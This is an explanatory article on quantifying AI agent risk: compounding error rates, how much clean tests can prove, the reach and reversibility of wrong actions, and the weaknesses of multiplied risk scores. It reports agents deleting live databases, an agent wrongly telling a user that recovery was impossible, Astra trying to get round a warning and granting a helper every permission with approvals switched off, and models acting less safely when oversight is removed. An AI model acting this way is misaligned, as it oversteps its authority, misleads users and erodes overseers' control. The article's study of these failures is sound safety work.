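| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | Almost certain |
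| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An agent that is right on 99.9% of its steps is more likely than not to do something harmful over 1,000 steps. To keep the chance below 1% over the same run, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step.

The chance of at least one harmful action is the right figure when a single one would be a disaster, as with a live database. For small, frequent losses, the expected number of harmful actions is more useful. If the refund agent gets 1 refund in 1,000 wrong, it has an 86% chance of making at least one mistake on any day, but it averages only two wrong refunds a day, or about $80, which the retailer can probably absorb.

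The formula also treats all harm alike. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a run of 1,000 steps contains about eight of them. If each of those has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of an irreversible mistake is 0.8%, far below the 63% chance of any mistake. This estimate is too low because an agent can add irreversible actions that its task did not call for, as the PocketOS agent did when it made a deletion. Counting the irreversible actions in ordinary use gives little idea of how many an agent will add when it goes wrong.

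The chance of harm may also differ from step to step. An agent may notice that it misread an amount and correct the mistake before paying, in which case the formula overstates the risk. An agent may also carry an early misunderstanding into every later step.

OpenAI's tests of dots, the always-on agents it launched in September 2026, provide some evidence that the risk grows with longer runs. OpenAI gave a dot an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one. The dot's permissions often changed between tasks, and the user did not always say so, so the dot had to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. The dot exceeded its authority in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. The violations were moderate, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, and none was severe.

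These results allow a rough check of the formula. A run with five intermediate tasks has seven in all, so a rate of 8.6% implies about a 1.3% chance of going wrong on each task. At that rate, a run of twelve tasks would go wrong about 14% of the time, but the dots went wrong 19.7% of the time. The gap could be noise, since the number of runs is unclear. It could also mean that a dot gets less careful about its limits as old permissions accumulate, in which case the formula understates the risk of long runs.

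Extra time alone had no such effect. In another test, Astra was warned not to take an action. It tried to get round the warning in 17.2% of runs when it had four minutes and in 15.0% when it had a simulated year. OpenAI cautions that the model did less work in the one-year setting, so the slightly lower rate may not mean better behaviour. The two tests suggest that changes of task and permission are riskier than time itself. The retailer could reduce this risk by starting a new session for every refund request, so a permission granted for one customer cannot carry over to the next.

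### What a clean test can prove

Before launch, the retailer might test its agent on 3,000 past requests and find no wrong refunds. The error rate could still be above zero. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, n clean tests are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is because (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n clean tests at a failure rate of p, falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

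For 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit is 0.1%. The refund agent could therefore pass every test and still make two wrong refunds a day. Ruling out more than one wrong refund a week would take about 42,000 clean tests. Ruling out more than one a year would take about 2.2 million, which is as many refunds as the agent handles in three years.

Published safety results often come from far fewer tests. OpenAI planted misleading hints in the notifications that prompt dots to act on their own, and saw no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 2%. When OpenAI explicitly changed a dot's permissions in the middle of a task, the dot responded correctly in all 17 cases, but that many successes cannot rule out a failure rate of about one in six.

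The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the real work. If the retailer writes 30 basic requests and makes 100 versions of each by changing the names and amounts, it has 3,000 tests but may learn little more than it would from the original 30. The person or program that marks the tests also has to recognise wrong refunds. If the marker misses half of them, the upper limit doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

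A test of this size can show that an agent isn't making frequent mistakes, but not that a disaster is rare enough to ignore. For the worst outcomes, the retailer therefore has to rely on limiting what the agent can do.

### More agents

Errors are even less likely to be independent when there are several agents. Suppose the retailer runs 100 copies of its agent, and each copy has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault on a given day. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one copy fails is 63%, but it's practically impossible for all of them to fail together. If the copies share every fault, the chance of any failure is only 1%, but all 100 fail at once. The average is one failed copy a day in both cases. Real copies are somewhere in between, and probably closer to the second case when they have the same model and instructions.

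Shared faults also make a checking agent less effective. If the agent gets 1 refund in 100 wrong and a checking agent catches nine out of ten of those mistakes, only 1 refund in 1,000 should go out wrong. But if both agents use the same model and misread the returns policy in the same way, the checker will approve the mistaken refunds, and the error rate could stay close to 1 in 100.

Before their work for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues wrote *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The paper argues that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, and it describes six ways a group can fail. The examples below apply them to a version of the retailer with several specialised agents.

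| Type of failure | What it could look like at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Cascading errors | One agent misreads a purchase date, and every later agent relies on it |
| Poor communication | A summary leaves out that the customer has already had a refund |
| Monoculture collapse | All the agents use the same model and misunderstand the same policy |
| Conformity bias | An agent that had the right answer gives way to three that are wrong |
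| Poor understanding of other agents | The payment agent assumes that another agent has checked for fraud |
| Mixed motives | One agent tries to close cases quickly while another tries to limit refunds |

In OpenAI's simulation, one agent gave another excessive permissions. A user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would repair failing code checks and merge the results once they met certain conditions. OpenAI found that Astra gave the helper every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. This single overstep would have left the helper with those permissions on every hourly run.

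Agents can also pick up bad instructions from one another. OpenAI put agents in a test environment with a message board full of improper requests, such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and the smaller GPT-6 Sol in 11%, while Astra never did. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the comparison between models is more informative than the percentages themselves.

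A bad habit could also spread without instruction if agents copy what they see. At the retailer, an agent might discover that paying a doubtful claim closes the case faster than investigating it. If other agents can read its case notes, they might do the same. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this, and the error rate from the 3,000 solo tests would no longer apply.

For this reason, the retailer needs to test its agents as a group. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and exposing the organisation to real consequences only gradually. The retailer could first run all its agents on past requests with payments switched off, then let them handle 100 live refunds a day. During this trial, a fault shared by all the agents could lose at most $50,000 a day instead of $1 million, assuming one payment per request. But even 30 days without a mistake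 would cover only 3,000 refunds.

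## How is the reach of a wrong action measured, and how much of it can be undone?

Testing can't rule out a rare disaster, so the retailer also needs to know how large one could be. The easiest way to start is to count what the refund agent can reach: 300,000 customer records, the same number of email recipients, three systems (customer database, payment and email), and $1 million a day at one payment per request.

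These counts are quick to make and easy for an outsider to check. They can't be combined into a single figure, because there is no standard way to convert emails into dollars. They also leave out any effects beyond what the agent touches directly.

### Following permissions and dependencies

Even the direct count depends on how much the agent's tools can reach, as well as on which tools it has. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses its owner's access token for GitHub, a website where programmers store code. One type of token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can change something, in every repository (a project's store of code) that the owner can access. If the owner can access five repositories, the agent has 80 combinations of tool and repository through which it could do damage. If the owner can access 200, the same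 tools give it 3,200.

A permission graph shows this difference. It has a point for each person, agent and resource, and a line wherever one may access another. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), user A has a line to their own calendar but not to user B's, and the agent has its own lines. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agents' permissions, describes measuring reach as the set of all resources that someone can get to in such a graph.

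The count is only as accurate as the graph. If Crane had drawn a graph for the PocketOS agent, it would probably have shown no connection to the live database, because that connection depended on a token in an unrelated file.

A permission graph also leaves out an action's downstream effects. Suppose that paying a refund marks the item as returned. If the agent refunds a customer who has kept the item, it directly changes only one order, but the website then adds the item to its stock and sells it to a second customer, whose order the warehouse can't fill. Finding that effect requires another graph that links each system to those that rely on it.

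*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, separates two kinds of reach. Scale is the number of people or things an action affects directly, and system dependency is how much else relies on them. An edit to a company-wide email template has a tiny scale because it changes only one file, but its system dependency is high because it alters the emails of every team that uses the template.

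Anyone measuring the reach of a wrong action has to decide how many steps of its effects to trace. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI repairs to faulty software, stops after three steps because effects further away made up less than 2% of the disruption in a pilot study. Three steps may be too few for a business process, in which a wrong refund can pass through the accounts and reach a tax return months later.

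Other agents can also extend an agent's reach. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) draws a graph of which agents can influence which. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Suppose the refund agent records a reason for each return, and a purchasing agent uses those reasons to decide what to reorder. If the refund agent wrongly records "faulty" for a week, the purchasing agent may stop ordering a good product. Parisel would count the purchasing agent's powers towards the refund agent's reach, even though the refund agent has no access to purchasing.

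A graph like this soon connects almost everything, so Parisel keeps only the links that span a large enough distance within the organisation. The company chooses the cut-off. The distance between two resources is 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, multiplied by a factor from 1 to 2 for sensitivity. Before adjusting for sensitivity, two resources in different departments (D = 0) are 0.5 apart, two in the same department (D = 1) are 0.125 apart, and two in the same team (D = 2) are about 0.03 apart.

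This method finds unexpected links between distant parts of a company, but the distance a link spans is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. With a cut-off of 0.5, the graph would omit a link between an agent that prepares payments and one that approves them if both worked only within the finance department. Parisel leaves such close links to ordinary access controls. The remaining links show only that influence is possible, so this measure of reach is an upper limit.

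### Exposure before detection

For harm that builds up, the retailer can estimate the worst case by multiplying three figures:

exposure before detection = action rate × largest loss per action × time to detection

Suppose a fault makes the refund agent pay $500 on every request, and somebody notices after six hours. The agent handles about 83 requests an hour, or 500 in six hours, so the exposure is 500 × $500 = $250,000. Halving the payment, the request rate or the time halves the total. The retailer should count the time until the agent stops. If an alarm goes off at 3 a.m. and nobody reads it until 9 a.m., the retailer should count to 9 a.m.

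The action rate is the easiest figure to get wrong. If a fault makes the agent pay the same claim repeatedly, only the speed of the payment system limits how often it pays. At one payment a second, six hours of $500 payments would total $10.8 million. The retailer should therefore estimate the harm using the fastest rate its systems allow, which may be far above the usual rate.

An agent's speed can also cause harm. Shi and colleagues describe the Doubao AI phone, whose built-in agent could tap the screen for its user. In December 2025, users reportedly had their WeChat and Alipay accounts frozen after the agent tried to grab tickets and flash-sale goods for them. The users had asked for the tickets, and no single tap did any harm. But according to their reconstruction, the agent tapped every 50 milliseconds, and the apps' defences wrongly classified it as a malicious bot.

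The formula adds little when one action does all the damage, as in the PocketOS deletion, where the exposure was the largest loss per action. It also gives the loss before any recovery, and the retailer might get some of the $250,000 back.

### Restoring data and taking back effects

Getting the data back and undoing what happened in the world are separate problems. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

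- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS met only the first condition. Crane needed Railway's help to restore the offsite copy, and by then the missing bookings had disrupted car rentals on a Saturday.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. The examples here apply them to the retailer.

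| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent changed | Reading a customer's record |
| R1: restorable | Putting back a saved copy that meets all three conditions | Editing an internal case note |
| R2: compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable result | Paying a refund that the bank can still cancel for a small fee |
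| R3: hard to recover | A person, an outside organisation or open-ended effort | Paying a refund that only the customer can return |
| R4: irreversible | Nothing can take the action back or make up for it | Emailing a customer's record to a stranger |

The two refunds are the same action at different times. A mistaken payment moves from R2 to R3 once the bank's cancellation window closes, so slow detection both lets losses build up and makes recovery harder.

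Slow detection can also make recovery destructive. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. Merging the two sets of changes kept it, but when both edits fell on the same line, a person had to decide how to merge them. In a similar test on a small database, removing a table that the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a check for successful restoration would have passed.

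If the retailer restored last night's backup of its customer database at noon, it would likewise lose the morning's orders and address changes. These small staged tests show that a backup alone is a weak reason to call an action reversible, though they don't measure how often rollback goes wrong in practice.

Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools from 20 collections that agents can connect to. They put 333 in R0 (tools that change nothing) and 115 in R4 (tools whose changes are irreversible), so by their count 57% of the tools that change something do so irreversibly. Only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample were irreversible, but that figure depends on how often agents use each tool, and they mostly use harmless ones.

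The 57% is a rough figure, based on classifications that AI helped draft. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving AI suggestions in batches, and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The draft may therefore understate how much is irreversible, although some of the disagreement came from unclear rules about what counts as an outside observer.

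The classes measure only whether anyone can undo an action, not how much the action matters. An email that gives the wrong opening hours and an email that gives a woman's address to her violent former partner are both R4, because the sender can't make the reader forget either. The first needs only a correction, so an organisation that used R4 as its measure of danger would put a lot of effort into preventing minor errors.

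Database research in the 1980s introduced the idea of compensating for an action that nobody can reverse, and called a long job made of such steps a saga. For example, if a flight booking falls through, a saga cancels the hotel. *Revisable by Design* (2026) adapts this idea to agents. It gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which depends on the task's tools and is known before the agent starts. *POLAR* (2026) also scores reversibility by degree. A score fixed in advance helps with planning, but it can't account for an action that nobody expected, such as the PocketOS deletion.

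It also matters who carries out the recovery. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user asking Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent believed it had worked and moved the files one by one to a place that didn't exist, which destroyed them. Asked to reverse this, it looked for the files in the folder it thought it had made. In another case, Replit's agent deleted a live database and told its user that a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and got the data back. Both agents were wrong about whether the data still existed. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need systems outside the agent, with logs, saved versions or backups set up beforehand.

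### Twelve classes of action

Grading every tool is a lot of work, so some organisations will prefer to grade broad types of action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes twelve classes of action for banks and similar firms. Its first author is a former acting head of the US regulator for national banks.

| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
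|---|---|---|
| A1: read or retrieve | Look up transactions, read case files | Not applicable |
| A2: analyse or compute | Score, simulate | Not applicable |
| A3: draft for a person | Write a memo or a draft filing | Fully reversible |
| A4: recommend or route | Suggest a decision, escalate a case | Fully reversible |
| A5: write internally | Add case notes, update a customer file | Reversible |
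| A6: submit or commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Semi-reversible |
| A7: communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8: transact within bounds | Block a card, trade within a cancellation window | Partially reversible |
| A9: move funds | Release a wire transfer, settle a payment | Irreversible |
| A10: file with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
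| A11: change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, put software into live use | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| A12: delegate or spawn | Create other agents, give them credentials | Amplifying |

The refund agent belongs in A1, A7 and A9. The classes are easy to apply because a bank can compare them with the permissions it already records. Hsu and colleagues also ask the bank to list the classes that an agent must not use, so that a tester has specific classes to try.

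The table orders actions by more than how easily they can be undone. Blocking a card (A8) is easier to undo than notifying a customer (A7), but comes after it because the consequences can be greater. A11 and A12 are at the end mainly because they increase what an agent can do next. An administrator can withdraw a permission in seconds, but that doesn't undo what an agent has already done with it. OpenAI's Astra took an A12 action when it gave its hourly helper every available action, and the reach of that decision depended on everything the helper might then do.

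Grading by type also hides differences within a type. A $40 refund and a $4 million wire transfer are both A9. The retailer can ask for its $40 back and absorb the loss if the customer refuses, so it might reasonably treat the refund as compensable. A bank that has sent $4 million to the wrong account would be unwise to assume the recipient will return it.

Hsu and colleagues consider an unsupervised read-only agent less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, judging by the type of action alone. They record data sensitivity separately and note that it can raise the read-only agent's risk considerably. Combinations also need separate treatment, because if one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a transaction and a third submits it, the group can do what none of them could do alone. Waghmare and Sufi's software handles one such combination by treating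 any outgoing message as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the recipient is on an approved list.

### Do agents allow for risk themselves?

In principle, an agent could weigh reach and reversibility before each action. It would issue a small refund without pausing but stop before sending a customer's record to an unfamiliar address. Shang and colleagues tested how well agents do this.

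They started with 157 recordings of agents doing ordinary tasks that carried some risk, with no attacker involved. They cut each recording off where the risk first appeared, or just before the agent acted on it, and had a model produce the next step. They then rewrote the recordings to change one of six things at a time:

- Harm intensity: what the action itself does, such as sending a scheduling error or sending leaked passwords.
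- Scale: how many people or things it directly touches.
- Target susceptibility: how vulnerable the affected person or thing is, such as an adult or a child.
- System dependency: how much else relies on whatever it touches.
- Oversight: whether anyone or anything can stop the action before it takes effect.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can restore things afterwards.

For reversibility, the edit might replace a command that moves a file to a recycle bin with one that deletes it permanently. The user's request and the agent's earlier steps stayed the same, and reviewing models discarded edits that changed anything else important. Shang and colleagues also made versions with and without a safe way to fulfill the request. They tested 20 models on the resulting 1,249 scenarios, and three AI judges decided whether each response was safe. In a check of 84 responses, a larger panel of judges agreed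 with human labels 79% of the time, so differences of a few points mean little.

The five leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of scenarios where there was a safe way to do the task. When there was no safe way, and the agent had to ask, refuse or suggest something else, they acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of scenarios. Most of the other models did much worse.

Among scenarios with no safe way to comply, unsafe responses were most common in those edited for oversight (60% on average) and scale (57%), and less common in those edited for target susceptibility (41%) and harm intensity (38%). These averages don't show whether the edit caused the unsafe responses, since a model might have acted unsafely in the original scenario too. A better test is to take only the cases where a model acted safely in the original and count how many became unsafe after the edit.

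| Model | Became unsafe at a larger scale | Became unsafe without oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 13 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 12 | 4 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 11 | 7 of 13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
| All nine models compared | 14 of 78 (18%) | 45 of 86 (52%) |

An agent that was careful with one customer's data was therefore usually careful with many customers' data. The 57% average for scale seems mostly to reflect scenarios that the models were already handling badly. Some of the 18% may also be due to chance, because a model can respond differently when given the same scenario twice.

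Removing oversight had a much larger effect. About half of the safe responses became unsafe, even though an agent should be more careful when nobody is there to catch a mistake. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to send an outside marketing agency a file of customers' names, emails and phone numbers, and eight of the nine models did not send it. When the user approved the sharing in advance and said they would be unavailable, all nine sent the file, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 still mentioned the privacy risk.

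However, besides removing a check, that edit had the user give permission and describe the file as "standard marketing contact info", so a model could reasonably have thought the sharing was authorised. If other oversight edits worked the same way, the 52% partly measures how willing models are to take a user's word. That would still be a problem for businesses, where staff often give hurried approvals of this kind.

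Newer models have since replaced the ones that led this test, and may do better. But an organisation that relies on an agent to judge the reach of its own actions still needs to test that judgement with the supervision removed.

### Scoring a resource: Bounded Agents

An organisation can instead set the scores itself and enforce them outside the model. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives each resource a score for blast radius:

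score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Each input runs from 0 to 1. For a user's calendar entry, Muruaga sets scope at 0.1, irreversibility at 0.2 and sensitivity at 0.1, so the score is 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.14. The table gives all five of Muruaga's examples. Its last two columns show the scores with equal weights and then with the highest of the three inputs as the score, the method Shi and colleagues use to combine similar factors.

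| Resource | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Muruaga's score | Equal weights | Highest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| Customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| Sending an external email | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Live database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.9 |

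Muruaga's default weights were chosen by judgement, and so were the inputs. With equal weights, which seem just as defensible, the customer's record moves above the external email. If the score is simply the highest input, both move above the live database. All three methods rank the calendar entry last, as one would expect without a formula.

Averaging can also understate a grave harm when its scope is small. If the retailer's agent sends one customer's record to their violent former partner, scope might be 0.1 while irreversibility and sensitivity are both 1.0. The score is 0.64, which is lower than Muruaga's score for sending any external email. Using the highest input instead of the average raises the leak's score to 1.0, but then an email about opening hours also scores 1.0, because nobody can unsend it.

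Muruaga uses the scores to limit which resources an agent can use when another agent delegates work to it. Each session has a ceiling, and by default every delegation multiplies it by 0.7. An agent can use a resource only if the resource's score fits within what remains of its ceiling. If the first agent's ceiling is 0.9, it can use anything in the table. An agent it delegates to has a ceiling of 0.63, which rules out the live database, external email and customer records. After two more delegations the ceiling is 0.31, which allows only the calendar entry.

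Muruaga proves that the set of reachable resources cannot grow as work passes down the chain. The proof requires only that the scores stay consistent and that the ceiling never rises. It would hold even if the scores were random, so it is not evidence that 0.72 is the right score for a customer's record.

The ceiling also works as a running budget, and each use of a resource counts against it, but the scores can't sensibly be added. If every calendar edit uses 0.14, seven edits use 0.98, which is more than the 0.88 for the live database, even though seven wrong meetings are an annoyance and losing the database could close the company for days.

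The system doesn't check the details of a permitted action either, so it would treat a $400 refund and a $40 refund alike. In one of Muruaga's simulated-attack tests, it blocked every attempt to steal data by combining actions but let through 60% of the attacks that did direct harm, mainly because each of these needed only one permitted action. A refund with a misread decimal point, the refund agent's most ordinary mistake, is also a single permitted action, so the system would let it through.

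### Scoring a repair: GuardedAct

GuardedAct, a system by Cai and colleagues, is for repairing large applications made up of many small services. When something fails, an AI model proposes repairs of five kinds: restarting a service, draining it (sending it no new work), shifting its traffic elsewhere, limiting its rate of requests, or rolling back its configuration. GuardedAct scores each proposal by trying it on a simulated copy of the application.

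It then estimates the reach of the repair, B. For every service within three steps of the target, it multiplies the service's traffic, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the fraction of the simulation during which the repair made that service markedly slower or more error-prone. B is the sum of these products. GuardedAct combines it with r, a score for how easily somebody can undo that kind of repair:

rollback confidence = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

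Bmax is the largest reach, B, among the repairs proposed for the same incident. If a repair's rollback confidence is at least 0.6, GuardedAct carries it out automatically. Otherwise a person reviews it. A restart has an r of 0.10 because it can't be undone. If its reach is 40% of Bmax, its rollback confidence is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, so GuardedAct carries it out. At 50%, its rollback confidence is 0.55, so a person reviews it.

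Cai and colleagues tested this on a demonstration social network with 30 running components. They introduced five faults, such as a memory leak and a wrong setting, 100 times each, for a total of 500 trials.

| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Healthy services harmed | Average recovery time | Repairs sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 seconds | 0% |
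| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 seconds | 0% |
| AI model limited to the five kinds of repair | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 seconds | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 seconds | 35% |

GuardedAct recovered the application most often and harmed the fewest healthy services. Limiting the model to five kinds of repair, a step that needs no formula, accounted for more than half of the reduction in harm compared with letting it act directly. Simulation, scoring and human review together then reduced the harm from 14.2% to 5.2%.

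GuardedAct's recovery times look unrealistically short. It took 8.8 seconds longer than the model limited to five kinds of repair, and the simulation accounts for 8.2 of those seconds. That leaves an average of only 0.6 seconds, though people had to review 35% of the repairs. Either the review was nearly instant or the average excludes it, and an engineer woken at night would take much longer.

When Cai and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the rate of harm fell from 12% to under 2%, but recovery fell from 94% to 65% and the share of repairs that needed a person rose from 5% to 80%. They recommend a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70. That range comes from one application and five faults, so another organisation would have to find its own.

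The formula has two weaknesses that no threshold in that range removes. First, B can't exceed Bmax, so rollback confidence can't fall below r. Rolling back a configuration has an r of 0.90, so it always passes, however much of the application it disrupts. Second, that guaranteed pass depends on the 0.90, and Cai and colleagues set the five values of r from only 30 recoveries that they had labelled by hand.

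The other weakness is that Bmax depends on which other repairs the model proposes, so GuardedAct can carry out a repair automatically because the model also proposed something worse. Suppose a restart has a reach of 4 and the worst repair proposed for the same incident has a reach of 10. The restart scores 0.64 and runs automatically. In another incident, a restart has a reach of only 0.4, but it is the only repair proposed, so B equals Bmax. It scores 0.10 and goes to a person, even though its reach is a tenth of the first restart's.

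A passing score therefore doesn't mean that a repair has a small reach. GuardedAct also labels each repair's reach as low, medium or high by comparing it with 50 past incidents, but the rule for automatic repairs uses only rollback confidence. A fixed Bmax would rank the two restarts correctly. With Bmax at 10 in both incidents, the smaller restart would score 0.96 and the larger 0.64.

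## Can likelihood and impact be combined into one trustworthy risk score?

Muruaga's formula scores one resource at a time, and GuardedAct's scores one repair. An organisation with fifty agents also has to decide which need the most scrutiny, and a common approach is to give each agent a single score and sort the scores into tiers. The score is trustworthy only if agents with higher scores are likely to do more harm. That is hard to achieve with ratings, because they rank things without measuring how far apart they are.

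### Four ratings, multiplied

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) is a white paper from a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and it deals largely with AI that companies buy from vendors. An assessor imagines the worst that could happen if the system made a mistake or somebody misused it, then rates four factors and multiplies them:

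risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact radius

| Factor | Lowest rating | Highest rating | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | A convenience that nobody depends on | Revenue, safety or legal duties depend on it | 2: refunds matter, but staff could take over |
| Autonomy | Recommends, and a person reviews | Chains tools together and acts across systems | 3: pays without approval |
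| Permission | Reads a little nonsensitive data | Changes live systems or acts as other users | 3: issues payments and opens 300,000 records |
| Impact radius | Isolation and easy rollback contain any failure | Errors spread quickly and are hard to roll back | 2: can lose real money, but not the business |

The refund agent scores 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36. Suppose the retailer has a clerk approve every refund above $100 and lets the agent open only the record attached to the current request. Autonomy and permission each drop from 3 to 2, which lowers the score to 16. The Alliance promoted this sensitivity as an advantage in *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a preview of the white paper, because it shows companies which changes lower their scores fastest.

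The tier determines how much of the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix applies. The matrix is a catalogue of more than 240 control objectives in 18 areas. Low-risk systems need only the basics, such as access controls and a usage policy, and can get fast-track approval. Medium-risk systems need most of the catalogue, including monitoring, model testing and a plan for AI incidents. High-risk systems need every relevant control, plus independent audits at least once a year and a way to shut the system down.

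The white paper has no numerical boundaries between these tiers. *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, a web page on measuring AI capabilities, gives ranges of 1–6 for low, 7–24 for medium and 25 or more for high, with each factor rated from 1 to 4. The white paper shows a scale from 1 to 3 but elsewhere calls it "five-point".

Its two sample scores don't clear this up. A tool that suggests marketing content has four ratings of 1 and a score of 1. An agent that can change access policies on live systems has ratings of 3, 2, 3 and 3, which multiply to 54, but its printed score is 48. No four ratings from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. Since 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 does, the figure may be left over from a draft with a four-point scale.

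The retailer's risk tier depends heavily on where the boundaries are set. A score of 36 is high risk under the reported boundaries but medium risk under Gamut's *ACRS*, a commercial scheme that multiplies four very similar ratings from 1 to 3 and starts its high tier at 37. The Cloud Security Alliance also gives a support chatbot that issues refunds under preset rules as an example of medium risk, because its mistakes cost money without endangering the company. That example is probably a better guide for the retailer than either set of numbers.

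Assessors can also disagree about the ratings. The Alliance advises a higher criticality rating for systems that control payments, which would raise the refund agent's score to 54. It also treats firm limits on an agent's actions as a reason for a middle autonomy rating. If the $500 cap counts as such a limit, the score falls to 24. Two careful assessors could therefore give the same agent scores that differ by a factor of 2.25, the same factor the retailer's two changes were supposed to achieve.

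### What goes wrong with the arithmetic

A rating of 3 for permission means more access than a rating of 2, but not 1.5 times as much. When the retailer cuts the agent's access from 300,000 records to one at a time, the rating falls by only a third.

The autonomy rating is just as insensitive. If the clerk had to approve refunds above $400 instead of $100, autonomy would still drop to 2 and the score would still be 16. But if a fault made the agent pay as much as it could on every request for six hours, it could lose $250,000 with no clerk, $200,000 with approval above $400, and $50,000 with approval above $100.

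*Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on risk assessment in IT security, proposes two tests for a score that combines likelihood and impact. Scenarios with similar risks should get the same score, and scenarios with the same score should have similar risks. Scores made by multiplying likelihood and impact ratings fail both tests. In the paper's example, which uses values like those in industry standards, two scenarios with the same score can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost one thousand.

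This happens because each step on a rating scale often stands for a multiple. Suppose one step up on any factor makes the expected harm ten times larger. On a four-point scale, a system rated 4-4-1-1 and one rated 2-2-2-2 both score 16. The first is six steps above the minimum and the second is four, so the first system's expected harm is 100 times larger.

A three-point scale avoids that error, since two systems can tie only if they have the same four ratings in a different order. But it gives different scores to systems that should tie. Multiplying ratings of 3-3-1-1 gives 9 and multiplying 2-2-2-2 gives 16, although both are four steps above the minimum. Adding the ratings would handle all of these cases correctly, but only if every step on every factor multiplied the risk by the same amount, and nobody has measured whether it does.

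Two systems can have the same ratings in a different order, and so the same score, but pose very different risks. An agent with free rein over a disposable test server might be 1-3-3-1. A system that recommends drug doses to doctors, using only published reference data, might be 3-1-1-3. Both score 9. If the dosing system also reads patients' records, its permission rating rises to 2 and its score to 18, which is still medium risk under either set of boundaries. Yet the Cloud Security Alliance lists AI that recommends medication doses as high risk, because clinicians may trust a wrong answer. It tells assessors to keep the four separate ratings as well as the total, and anyone who looked at them would spot the problem, but a company that looked only at the tier would miss it.

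People made similar complaints about risk matrices, the grids that combine a likelihood rating with a severity rating, long before AI agents existed. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) traces the dispute to Anthony Cox, who proved that a matrix can be worse than random, and it is easy to construct a case where this happens.

Suppose a risk matrix rates a yearly chance below 1% as 1 and a chance from 1% to 10% as 2, rates any loss from $10,000 to $1 million as 2, and multiplies the two ratings to get a score. A fault with a 0.9% chance of costing $900,000 has an expected cost of $8,100 a year and scores 2. A fault with a 2% chance of costing $15,000 has an expected cost of $300 a year and scores 4. If all of a company's risks came in pairs like this, somebody who used the matrix to pick the larger risk would always be wrong, which is worse than choosing at random.

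The example depends on larger losses being less likely, which is common. Where likelihood and severity rise together, a matrix will usually rank risks correctly. If one agent is honestly rated higher than another on every factor, it is the riskier one. Ratings are therefore good enough to separate the marketing tool from the agent that controls access to live systems. They are much less reliable in the middle of the range, where most business agents are and where the tier boundaries fall.

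### No term for the chance of error

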